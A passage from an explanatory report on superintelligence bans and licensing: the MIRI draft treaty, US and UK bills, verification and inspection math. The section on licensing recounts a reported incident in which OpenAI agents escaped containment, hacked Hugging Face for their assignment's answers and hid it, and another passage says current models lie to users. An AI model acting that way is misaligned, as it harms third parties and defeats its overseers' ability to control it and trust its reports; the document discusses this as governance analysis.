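The draft's upper limit on training compute is below what leading developers already use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of these are free to download, so they can't be recalled. The draft lets people keep using them but caps further training of any older model at 10^23 FLOP.

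Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They describe their numerical limits as guesses and set them low because setting them too high could be disastrous.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips at a declared site, where inspectors could watch them. The owners would still own the chips and could run existing models on them. The limit of 16 is a compromise, since a lower one would be safer but much harder to enforce. Few individuals own that many chips, and someone who secretly used 16 would need two years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their draft gives governments 120 days to move every covered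 cluster to a declared site, but in their timetable they don't expect the smallest ones to be registered until the second year.

Some AI chips are already hard to trace. By one estimate, smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 10,000 of them (1% of the upper estimate) stayed hidden and someone assembled them in one place, they could reach the banned level of computation in a little over a day.

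New chips are easier to control. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic industry makes this harder, but Scher and colleagues still think it is quite feasible.

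Inspectors would then have to check that the declared chips only run old models and do not train new ones. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables can help prevent training in a data centre. Inspectors could also measure the data centre's power use or repeat some of its calculations. If they couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

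This arrangement depends on existing models being too weak to do much harm. If a model could automate AI research, running it would help build its successor, so inspectors would have to monitor what people used it for, which is much harder than detecting training. Scher and colleagues did not think models were obviously that capable in August 2025. Progress since then has probably weakened this assumption more than any of their other technical assumptions.

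### Restricting research

Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit on training compute loses its force unless research stops too. Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many small sites
- better manufacturing of AI chips
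- faster or more efficient chip designs

Some of this research could continue under monitoring. The rest would be illegal to do, fund, publish or teach. AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but can't see how to stop superintelligence without it.

Some proponents of a ban think the number of people to watch is manageable. Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and a new approach might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Inspectors would be most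 likely to miss such a group, and the chip controls would do little to stop it.

Choosing the inspectors is also difficult. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses the MIRI draft as its example, the choice affects both the security risks and whether governments would accept the checks. Those concerns have to be weighed against the need to convince countries that distrust each other that all of them are complying. For instance, American officials might believe only American inspectors' reports on a Chinese laboratory, while Chinese officials would assume that some of those inspectors were spies.

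Scher and colleagues cite as one precedent the secrecy law at issue in the *Progressive* case, which worked poorly once the information was already in libraries. Much of the knowledge needed for advanced AI is also public. A research ban could stop people from adding to it, and most scientists would probably obey because they want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison.

### What happens to violators

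A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and ask for a surprise inspection. If the council agrees, inspectors must get access within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The council decides by consensus, however, so the United States and China could each veto a surprise inspection of a site on their own soil or a formal finding that they had broken the agreement. Baruch had insisted in 1946 that no country should be able to veto its own punishment, and the Soviet Union rejected his plan. Scher and colleagues give the two strongest countries a veto, presumably because neither would join without one. They rely instead on routine inspections, which continue without a vote, and on each side's spies and satellites.

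Penalties start with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If those fail, or there isn't time to try them, Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could take them against another member or an outsider without asking the council first, although the council would review them afterwards. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The two council members would therefore rely, as a last resort, on much the same threat of sabotage against each other that rivals could make without an agreement.

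Leaving the agreement is also harder than leaving the NPT. A member must give 12 months' notice instead of three, and during that year it must hand over or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

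The parts of the draft work in different ways:

| Part of the draft | How it works |
|---|---|
| Control of chip production and large clusters | Prevention, if builders need many chips and can't get them elsewhere |
| Approval of medium-sized training runs | Prevention at declared sites, because inspectors are present before training starts |
| Surprise inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Detection |
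| Research restrictions | Mostly deterrence by punishment, since inspectors can't stop people from thinking |
| Sanctions | Deterrence by punishment |
| Sabotage, seizure and air strikes | Deterrence by denial, and prevention if the attack succeeds in time |
| Giving up chips on withdrawal | Prevention if the departing country cooperates, otherwise deterrence |

The measures together aim to prevent superintelligence outright, but only the chip controls could stop a builder who ignores every threat. Even those controls depend on governments continuing to cooperate, because the chips would still be on national territory. A government that seized a site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, 10^26 in 12 days and 10^27 in about four months. The time other governments would have to respond depends on how much computing power a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows.

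Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen the breakout time to perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues considered this but chose to keep the chips, because they are so useful and a milder plan is easier to accept. They are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

### The draft's admitted weaknesses

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they were less confident that it would be enough later. If AI came to need far less computing power, or if an approach other than today's neural networks succeeded, chip controls would no longer be enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the point at which a control stops working for this reason its "enforcement breaking point".

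They also concede that governments lacked the political will, since neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says, however, that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. It also describes a gradual route in which the two countries would first track their chips and notify each other of large training runs, then test inspections together before agreeing on limits. This seems more realistic than expecting them to sign all fifteen articles at once, but AI would keep advancing during the early stages.

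The halt might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems (making AI reliably pursue what people intend) and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the nearest precedent is perhaps START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons and accepted detailed inspections. It was meant to last 15 years and outlived the Soviet Union. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty, accusing the United States of breaking it. Rival powers can evidently accept intrusive inspections for a long time, but a halt lasting decades would have to survive at least one bad period in their relations.

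### The Sanders–Casar and Sobel bills

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that "advanced" means trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. About 30 models had passed the bill's threshold by 2025. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

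A ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. The bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and also one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader because it covers systems that merely match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models on sale today arguably fit that description.

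The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. Banning systems that show early warning signs makes sense when building superintelligence itself could be fatal. But Scher and colleagues note that current models already lie to their users, so a literal reading might prohibit products that millions of people use. If the department read the words more loosely to avoid this, companies would argue over every case.

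Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties cover attempts, which is essential because there might be nobody left to enforce the law if an attempt succeeded. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though this would help only if people still controlled it.

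The bill mostly combines deterrence by punishment with licensing. A company would have to submit its plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it publicly, which would give officials a chance to step in early. But the bill does not move chips into monitored sites, so officials would have to detect any company that trained a model in secret. In March 2026, Sanders had introduced a measure closer to controlling a precursor, a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passed AI safety laws. The moratorium would have left existing data centres running. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred it to the commerce committee.

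Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the September bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would rather call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, a usage that could make it harder to agree on a legal definition.

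In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

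Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbench MPs a short slot to argue for a new law. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills rarely pass without government support, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. The letter's request for an international agreement may therefore matter more than the bill.

### Regulation without a ban

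Other American proposals would let companies continue under supervision. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills on 4 December, excluding the Sanders–Casar bill. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI and can block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The mildest proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the first version in July with Democratic support. That version would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, has since produced a revised version, which still sets no binding federal safety standards.

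Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also allow the government to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which is the closest any of the three proposals comes to a pause. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

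According to Hashim and colleagues, the Trump administration already requires something like the approval in Schiff's bill, but without a law requiring it. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A president can set up such an arrangement much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can quickly drop it.

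The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

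| Measure | What it would stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and related research | A research group's draft |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI until rules exist | Introduced, with little chance of passing |
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence in Britain | Introduced, without government support |
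| MONITOR Act | Release of models without approval | Introduced, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Models the regulator blocks, and possibly rapid growth in capabilities | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Models the regulator blocks | Revised, not law |
| Paris Call | Nothing | Signed, voluntary |

Even modest bills have moved slowly. Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

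### Banning or licensing

People who prefer licensing to a ban point out that AI is useful and that most models are not about to destroy humanity. A regulator can block the dangerous ones and allow the rest. It can also learn from experience and tighten its standards as models improve, whereas a ban requires lawmakers to decide now what would be too dangerous.

One difficulty with licensing superintelligence is that a licence to release a model does nothing about harm that occurs while the developer is still training or testing it. Sanders's announcement of his bill cited an incident of this kind. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that, during a safety exercise, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. Those agents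 did limited damage, but a superintelligence that did the same would already have caused the harm that the licence was meant to prevent. A licensing system would therefore have to require approval before training and monitoring throughout.

Regulators also make mistakes. A regulator with an independent 95% chance of recognising each dangerous model would still have a 40% chance of approving at least one out of ten. Licensing works better for aircraft because engineers understand why aircraft fail, and because aviation continues after a crash, so they can apply what they learn from it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence, so no one could competently judge a licence application.

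That is a good argument against granting a licence today, but it doesn't show that licensing is the wrong system. A regulator could refuse every application until a developer proved its model safe, which would amount to a ban. The MIRI draft also includes licences for medium-sized training runs and conditions for lifting the ban. In practice, bans and licensing differ when the evidence is unclear. Nobody may proceed under a ban, whereas licensing officials face constant pressure from companies that have already spent billions, and a lenient appointee can approve a model without any change in the law.

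Another alternative is to direct AI towards defence instead of restricting it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that this may be more feasible, since it's unclear whether states could verify a ban or would accept the necessary monitoring. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers are likely to have a lasting advantage with at least one new technology, perhaps biological weapons, and that defences often arrive after the first attacks. States could pursue both approaches, and a halt would give defenders more time. But better security and vaccines would be little help against a superintelligence that can invent ways round them.

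### The case for racing ahead

Supporters of racing argue that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so the most responsible country should do it first. Trump put it more simply in September, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The argument has some force even for people who fear disaster. Suppose a government believes that its own project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a rival's has a 30% chance. Holding back raises the risk to 30% if the rival carries on, but cuts it to zero if the rival responds by stopping too. Holding back is therefore safer if the chance that the rival will also stop is more than one in three.

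A government that thinks its own project is safer, putting the risk at 5% instead of 20%, should hold back only if its rival is more than 83% likely to do the same. Much of the disagreement is about whether a leading country could be that much safer than its rival. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because no developer can reliably control a model's goals with today's methods, and racing leaves less time to improve those methods. Governments are also tempted to overrate their own caution, and each side in a race can make that mistake.

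Some people would keep developing AI up to a certain point and then stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Pausing later would give the world more of AI's benefits and let researchers study the powerful systems they were trying to make safe. Some hope those systems could do much of the alignment research themselves.

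Scher and colleagues would stop AI development much earlier, before AI can automate it. A later pause would have to control both the training of new models and the use of existing ones, and early systems might not be trustworthy enough to help. They concede that a later pause might work if the field were far more cautious than it is now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

*Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that a pause would leave each country with an incentive to advance in secret. If one side caught the other in time, it would restart its own project whenever recovering its position was worth the extra cost and danger. The threat of a restart may deter cheating, but if it fails, carrying it out means that two projects could cause a catastrophe instead of one. Scher and colleagues propose that the other side stop the cheater's project instead, by force if necessary.

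### A joint project

Countries could also build superintelligence together. A single international project would have no rival, so it could go slowly, and its members could agree beforehand how to share the results. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares an international monopoly to the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans and warns that it faces some of the same obstacles. Each country would have to trust the others not to run a secret project or take over the shared one.

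A joint project also does more to address the race to build superintelligence than the danger of the technology itself. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it makes little difference who builds it. If researchers do learn how, a joint project looks much more attractive than letting one country or company take control. The MIRI draft lists a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt, which would put the joint project after the ban.

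A joint project started today would still need a ban on everyone else's work, and most of the same inspections as a complete ban. It might be easier to agree on, because countries would get a share of something valuable in return for giving up their own projects. But its staff and funders might expect results, and stopping it on safety grounds could be harder than never starting it.

### What a ban in one country can achieve

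Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory U.S. pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. Amodei repeated in February 2026 that he would support slowing down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

Scher and colleagues agree that one country can't solve the problem. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce a halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the current frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence.

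If AI progress is mostly steady work, an American ban delays the first superintelligence by roughly the length of the American lead. Suppose instead that success depends on chance discoveries, and that American projects have a combined hazard rate of 8% a year and all other projects 2%. An American ban would then cut the chance of a success within ten years from 63% to 18%, but no American law could eliminate the remaining chance. The other projects might speed up once they saw a chance to win, or hire the researchers who had lost their jobs. They might also slow down if they had been relying on American ideas.

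A national ban by itself is therefore rate reduction, but some countries' bans could achieve more than others. An American ban could reach beyond its borders, because American companies design most AI chips and the US government can restrict their export. The Sanders–Casar bill would use export controls to help stop superintelligence elsewhere. A British ban would affect fewer projects and have much less influence over the chip supply. Sobel's bill would help mainly by showing that a government could pass such a law, which might make it easier to form the "coalition of the willing" that the letter to Burnham called for.

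National laws would be necessary even with a treaty, because a treaty between governments doesn't directly bind companies. The United States passed a separate law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its own industry, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol. Congress could pass a ban before any treaty exists and have it take full effect once China adopts an equivalent ban. This would answer the objection that the United States would lose its lead, and give American negotiators something definite to offer. However, American companies could keep working toward superintelligence until China agreed.

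## Hidden projects, cheaper methods and states outside the ban

Even if the United States, China and most other countries adopted a ban, somebody could keep developing the technology in secret. Better methods could also allow development with so few resources that the ban's limits no longer covered it, and a country that never joined could finish the work openly. A complete ban has to prevent all three for as long as it lasts.

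### The chance that a project stays hidden

Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance each year of finding a hidden project, and the project needs three years. It escapes only if they miss it three years in a row, a 12.5% chance. If there are ten such projects while the ban is in force, the chance that at least one escapes is 74%. To bring that down to 1%, inspectors would need a 90% chance of finding each project each year. If better methods then cut the work from three years to one, they would need a 99.9% chance.

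Inspectors also have to find the project early enough for governments to agree on a response and carry it out, which means while its breakout time is still longer than the response time. If the response takes a year, they have to find a three-year project in its first two years, and the chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds rises from 74% to 94%. If governments could respond within a month, the chance would be 76%. The IAEA's goal for detecting a theft of plutonium metal does not leave enough time to respond.

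Inspectors may need to find a dangerous AI model before its training ends, even if it hasn't yet done any harm. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The files for the best freely downloadable models total about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone, so inspectors who found a dangerous model the day after training finished might have to watch for copies indefinitely.

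### When most alarms are false

A search that covers many innocent sites produces many false alarms. Suppose one of 10,000 sites is breaking the rules, and inspectors use a test that detects a violator 95% of the time and wrongly flags an innocent site 1% of the time. They can expect about 100 false alarms and at most one correct alarm, so each alarm has about a 1% chance of being correct.

The figure of 10,000 sites is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about a hundred H100 chips. Only 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, according to the same research. With 1,000 sites instead of 10,000, an alarm from the same test would have a 9% chance of being right. A ban that has to cover small sites therefore needs much better tests, as well as more inspectors.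 The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament. At the same rate per site, 10,000 data centres would need about 23,000 a year.

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by checking each suspect again. A second, independent test of the same quality would clear about 99 of the 100 innocent suspects, and an alarm on both tests would be right 47% of the time. But the violator would have two chances to pass, so inspectors would miss it 10% of the time instead of 5%.

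False alarms could also damage the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that abandoned the agreement because of a single alarm could restart the race even though the suspected site was complying with the ban.

### Inspection games

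These calculations treat the violator as passive, but a real one would try to guess when the inspectors were coming. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, beginning with nuclear test bans. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) gives an inspector a fixed number of inspections, too few to cover the whole period. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes the same problem as a contest between a customs officer and a smuggler.

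The simplest version has two months, one inspection and a violator who can cheat at most once. An inspection always catches cheating that happens in the same month. The violator gains 1 by cheating successfully, loses 1 if caught and gets nothing for obeying, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse.

1. If the inspector always came in the first month, the violator would cheat in the second. If she always waited, the violator would cheat in the first.
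2. Both therefore do best by being unpredictable. With these payoffs, the inspector comes in the first month with a probability of one third, and the violator cheats in the first month with a probability of one third.
3. By the second month, the violator knows whether the inspector has been. If she has, it can cheat safely, and if she hasn't, she is certain to come, so it obeys.

The violator cheats successfully 44% of the time, gets caught 11% of the time and obeys 44% of the time. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 cuts successful cheating to 15%, but no finite penalty eliminates it.

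In 1966 Michael Maschler showed that the inspector can do better by committing to a random schedule and announcing the odds. If she commits to inspecting in the first month with a probability just over one third, the violator prefers to wait. It then cheats only if she has already used her inspection, which happens about a third of the time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends both results to a violator who can cheat repeatedly, for example by stealing nuclear material a little at a time until there is enough for a bomb. The inspector usually wouldn't know how many thefts have already succeeded, but her best schedule doesn't depend on that number.

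In these models, when the inspector is committed, violations happen only after the inspections run out. A treaty should therefore keep a country from knowing when it has had its last inspection. The MIRI draft limits surprise inspections to 20 a year, so after the twentieth a country would know that no more were coming that year, although routine monitoring would continue. If there are enough inspections for every period, the inspected country in these models always complies. Inspectors can come close to this at a declared data centre by staying there permanently, but not at a site they don't know about.

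### Combining several sources

The best reply to the figure of 74% is that inspectors wouldn't work alone. Suppose inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a project each year. A three-year project would then have a 0.2% chance of escaping all of them, and the chance that at least one of ten such projects escapes would be 2%. Mediocre sources can therefore be very effective together. However, a government that hides its own project can mislead inspectors, silence its officials and falsify its companies' records all at once.

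The record of nuclear arms control is encouraging but based on few cases. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest systems for checking non-proliferation, arms reductions and test bans have had no known major failures, whereas some weaker predecessors missed serious violations. The strong systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If they faced three and caught them all, a system that detects only half of such attempts would have a one-in-eight chance of doing the same. The record also excludes any violations that remain secret.

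Researchers have made progress on the equivalent checks for AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special monitoring hardware. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can usually reveal within a day that a site is training a model when its operator claims only to be running one. The most successful attempt to hide training from the meter nearly doubled the computing power required.

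These checks work only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites, and expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the ban's limits get lower. Data centres with at least 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, though this figure comes from a single analysis and intelligence agencies may do better. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected if a government is actively hiding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could still work if developers spread a project over many small sites.

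*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reviews 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on AI research, and predicts that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies will be best at exposing covert projects. Whistleblowing is much more likely to expose a project that many people know about. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it within three years is 0.2%. If only ten people know, the chance is 74%.

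The 1% could also be far too high, since Soviet officials kept a much larger biological weapons programme secret for years. Governments can try to raise it by rewarding and protecting whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives them 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But AI could remove much of the safeguard that whistleblowers provide, because a project that uses AI systems as its researchers needs few people who could expose it.

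### How fast the computing requirement falls

A ban that limits training compute can also become weaker without anyone breaking it, as better algorithms and data reduce the computing power that developers need. Estimates of how quickly this happens vary enormously:

- Scher and colleagues assume that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, in line with the historical trend.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.
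- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds a median of about 10, but individual comparisons range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, also gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 from a weighted average, or 16 if it uses the median instead.

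Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train today, a hundred times the upper limit in the MIRI draft. The table shows how long it would take for the compute needed to train the same model to fall below that limit, and then below the lower limit, under which nobody needs approval.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fits under 10^24 FLOP after | Fits under 10^22 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
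| Factor of 2 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| Factor of 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Factor of 10 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Factor of 60 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Computing power is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If that trend continues and the compute needed for a given result also falls by a factor of 10 a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $30,000 in three years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the run would cost about $1.1 million.

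Erosion might be slower under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a total gain of 22,000 times over a decade, but the gain for very small runs of 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20 times. Developers whom a ban confined to small runs might therefore benefit less from new methods than the earlier estimate suggests. But this is only limited reassurance, because 10^16 FLOP is a million times below even the lower limit in the MIRI draft.

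The estimates also measure how quickly developers can match abilities someone has already achieved. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better data, which can include the output of stronger models. If a ban stopped everyone from training stronger models, developers would have no better ones to copy.

### Lowering the limit and restricting research

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would start with a ban above 10^24 FLOP and have its members review the figure at least once a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for regulators to be able to change limits quickly, and proposes testing existing models to help decide where to set them.

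If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 10 a year, a limit that was right in January would be ten times too high a year later. Members could allow for this by setting the limit each January ten times lower than it needs to be at the time. A sudden advance is harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the historical rate.

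Each reduction in the limit also brings more people under the ban. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by a factor of 10 a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^19 within five years to exclude the same models. Eventually the ban would have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these, and think it would be wrong to try.

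For this reason, they want to slow the progress itself by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that making such research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, the hundredfold fall in the table, which takes two years at a factor of 10 a year, would take 20 years with 10% of the effort and 200 years with 1%. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Even so, research limits make a halt lasting decades much more plausible.

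Controlling chips would do little to enforce these limits. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which *Verifying Restrictions* cites, found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. It concludes that only very tight limits on computing power would dramatically slow new discoveries. But developers need larger experiments to find out which ideas work at full scale, and inspectors are more likely to notice those.

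Progress that has already happened is the hardest to deal with. Barnett rates better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse because people will still know a method once it is published, whereas a government that refuses inspections may later change its mind. The difficulty of reversing progress is a strong argument for acting early, even if nobody knows exactly when a ban would stop being enforceable. Barnett's suggestions for now, such as tracking chips and keeping their manufacture in a few places, would let AI companies continue their research.

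### The horsepox virus

Controls on smallpox have already become much less effective in this way. After health officials declared the disease eradicated in 1980, governments gathered the remaining known samples of the virus in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Guarding those samples controlled the virus well as long as nobody could make it from scratch.

A team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, made the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The work became public in 2017. Horsepox is a close relative of smallpox that isn't known to harm people, and it was probably extinct in nature. The project reportedly cost about $100,000 and took around six months. Another team had made the polio virus in a similar way in 2002, but the horsepox genome is about 28 times as long.

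Evans hoped the work would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that he had shown the world how to bring back smallpox, whose genetic sequence scientists had published in the 1990s. DNA had become cheaper to make, so smallpox samples were no longer the only source of the virus. This weakened the control on samples without any new law or broken treaty.

Governments can respond by controlling something else that people still need. Many DNA synthesis companies already check orders for dangerous sequences, and a law could require all of them to do so. That would work until small laboratories could easily make long pieces of DNA themselves. Smallpox also has an effective vaccine, but not every engineered virus would.

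### Defining what is forbidden

The horsepox work also shows how hard it is to decide what a ban should cover. A ban on making smallpox would have allowed the project, although much of what the team learned applies to smallpox. Extending the ban to all related viruses would have covered the project, but would also have blocked research on a vaccine.

Superintelligence is harder to define because it doesn't exist yet. Miotti's draft bans AI that "exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains", but nobody could safely test for that, which is also true of the MIRI draft's definition. A limit on training compute avoids this problem, although it may not track the danger well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a critic, Hooker, who considers the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

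Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model also covers any model that could help build a dangerous successor, or could be modified to do so. This makes sense as a margin of safety. But nobody can currently establish the limits of what a model could do, so its developer might never be able to prove that it falls outside the definition. Officials would have to choose between banning useful models and allowing some that might be dangerous.

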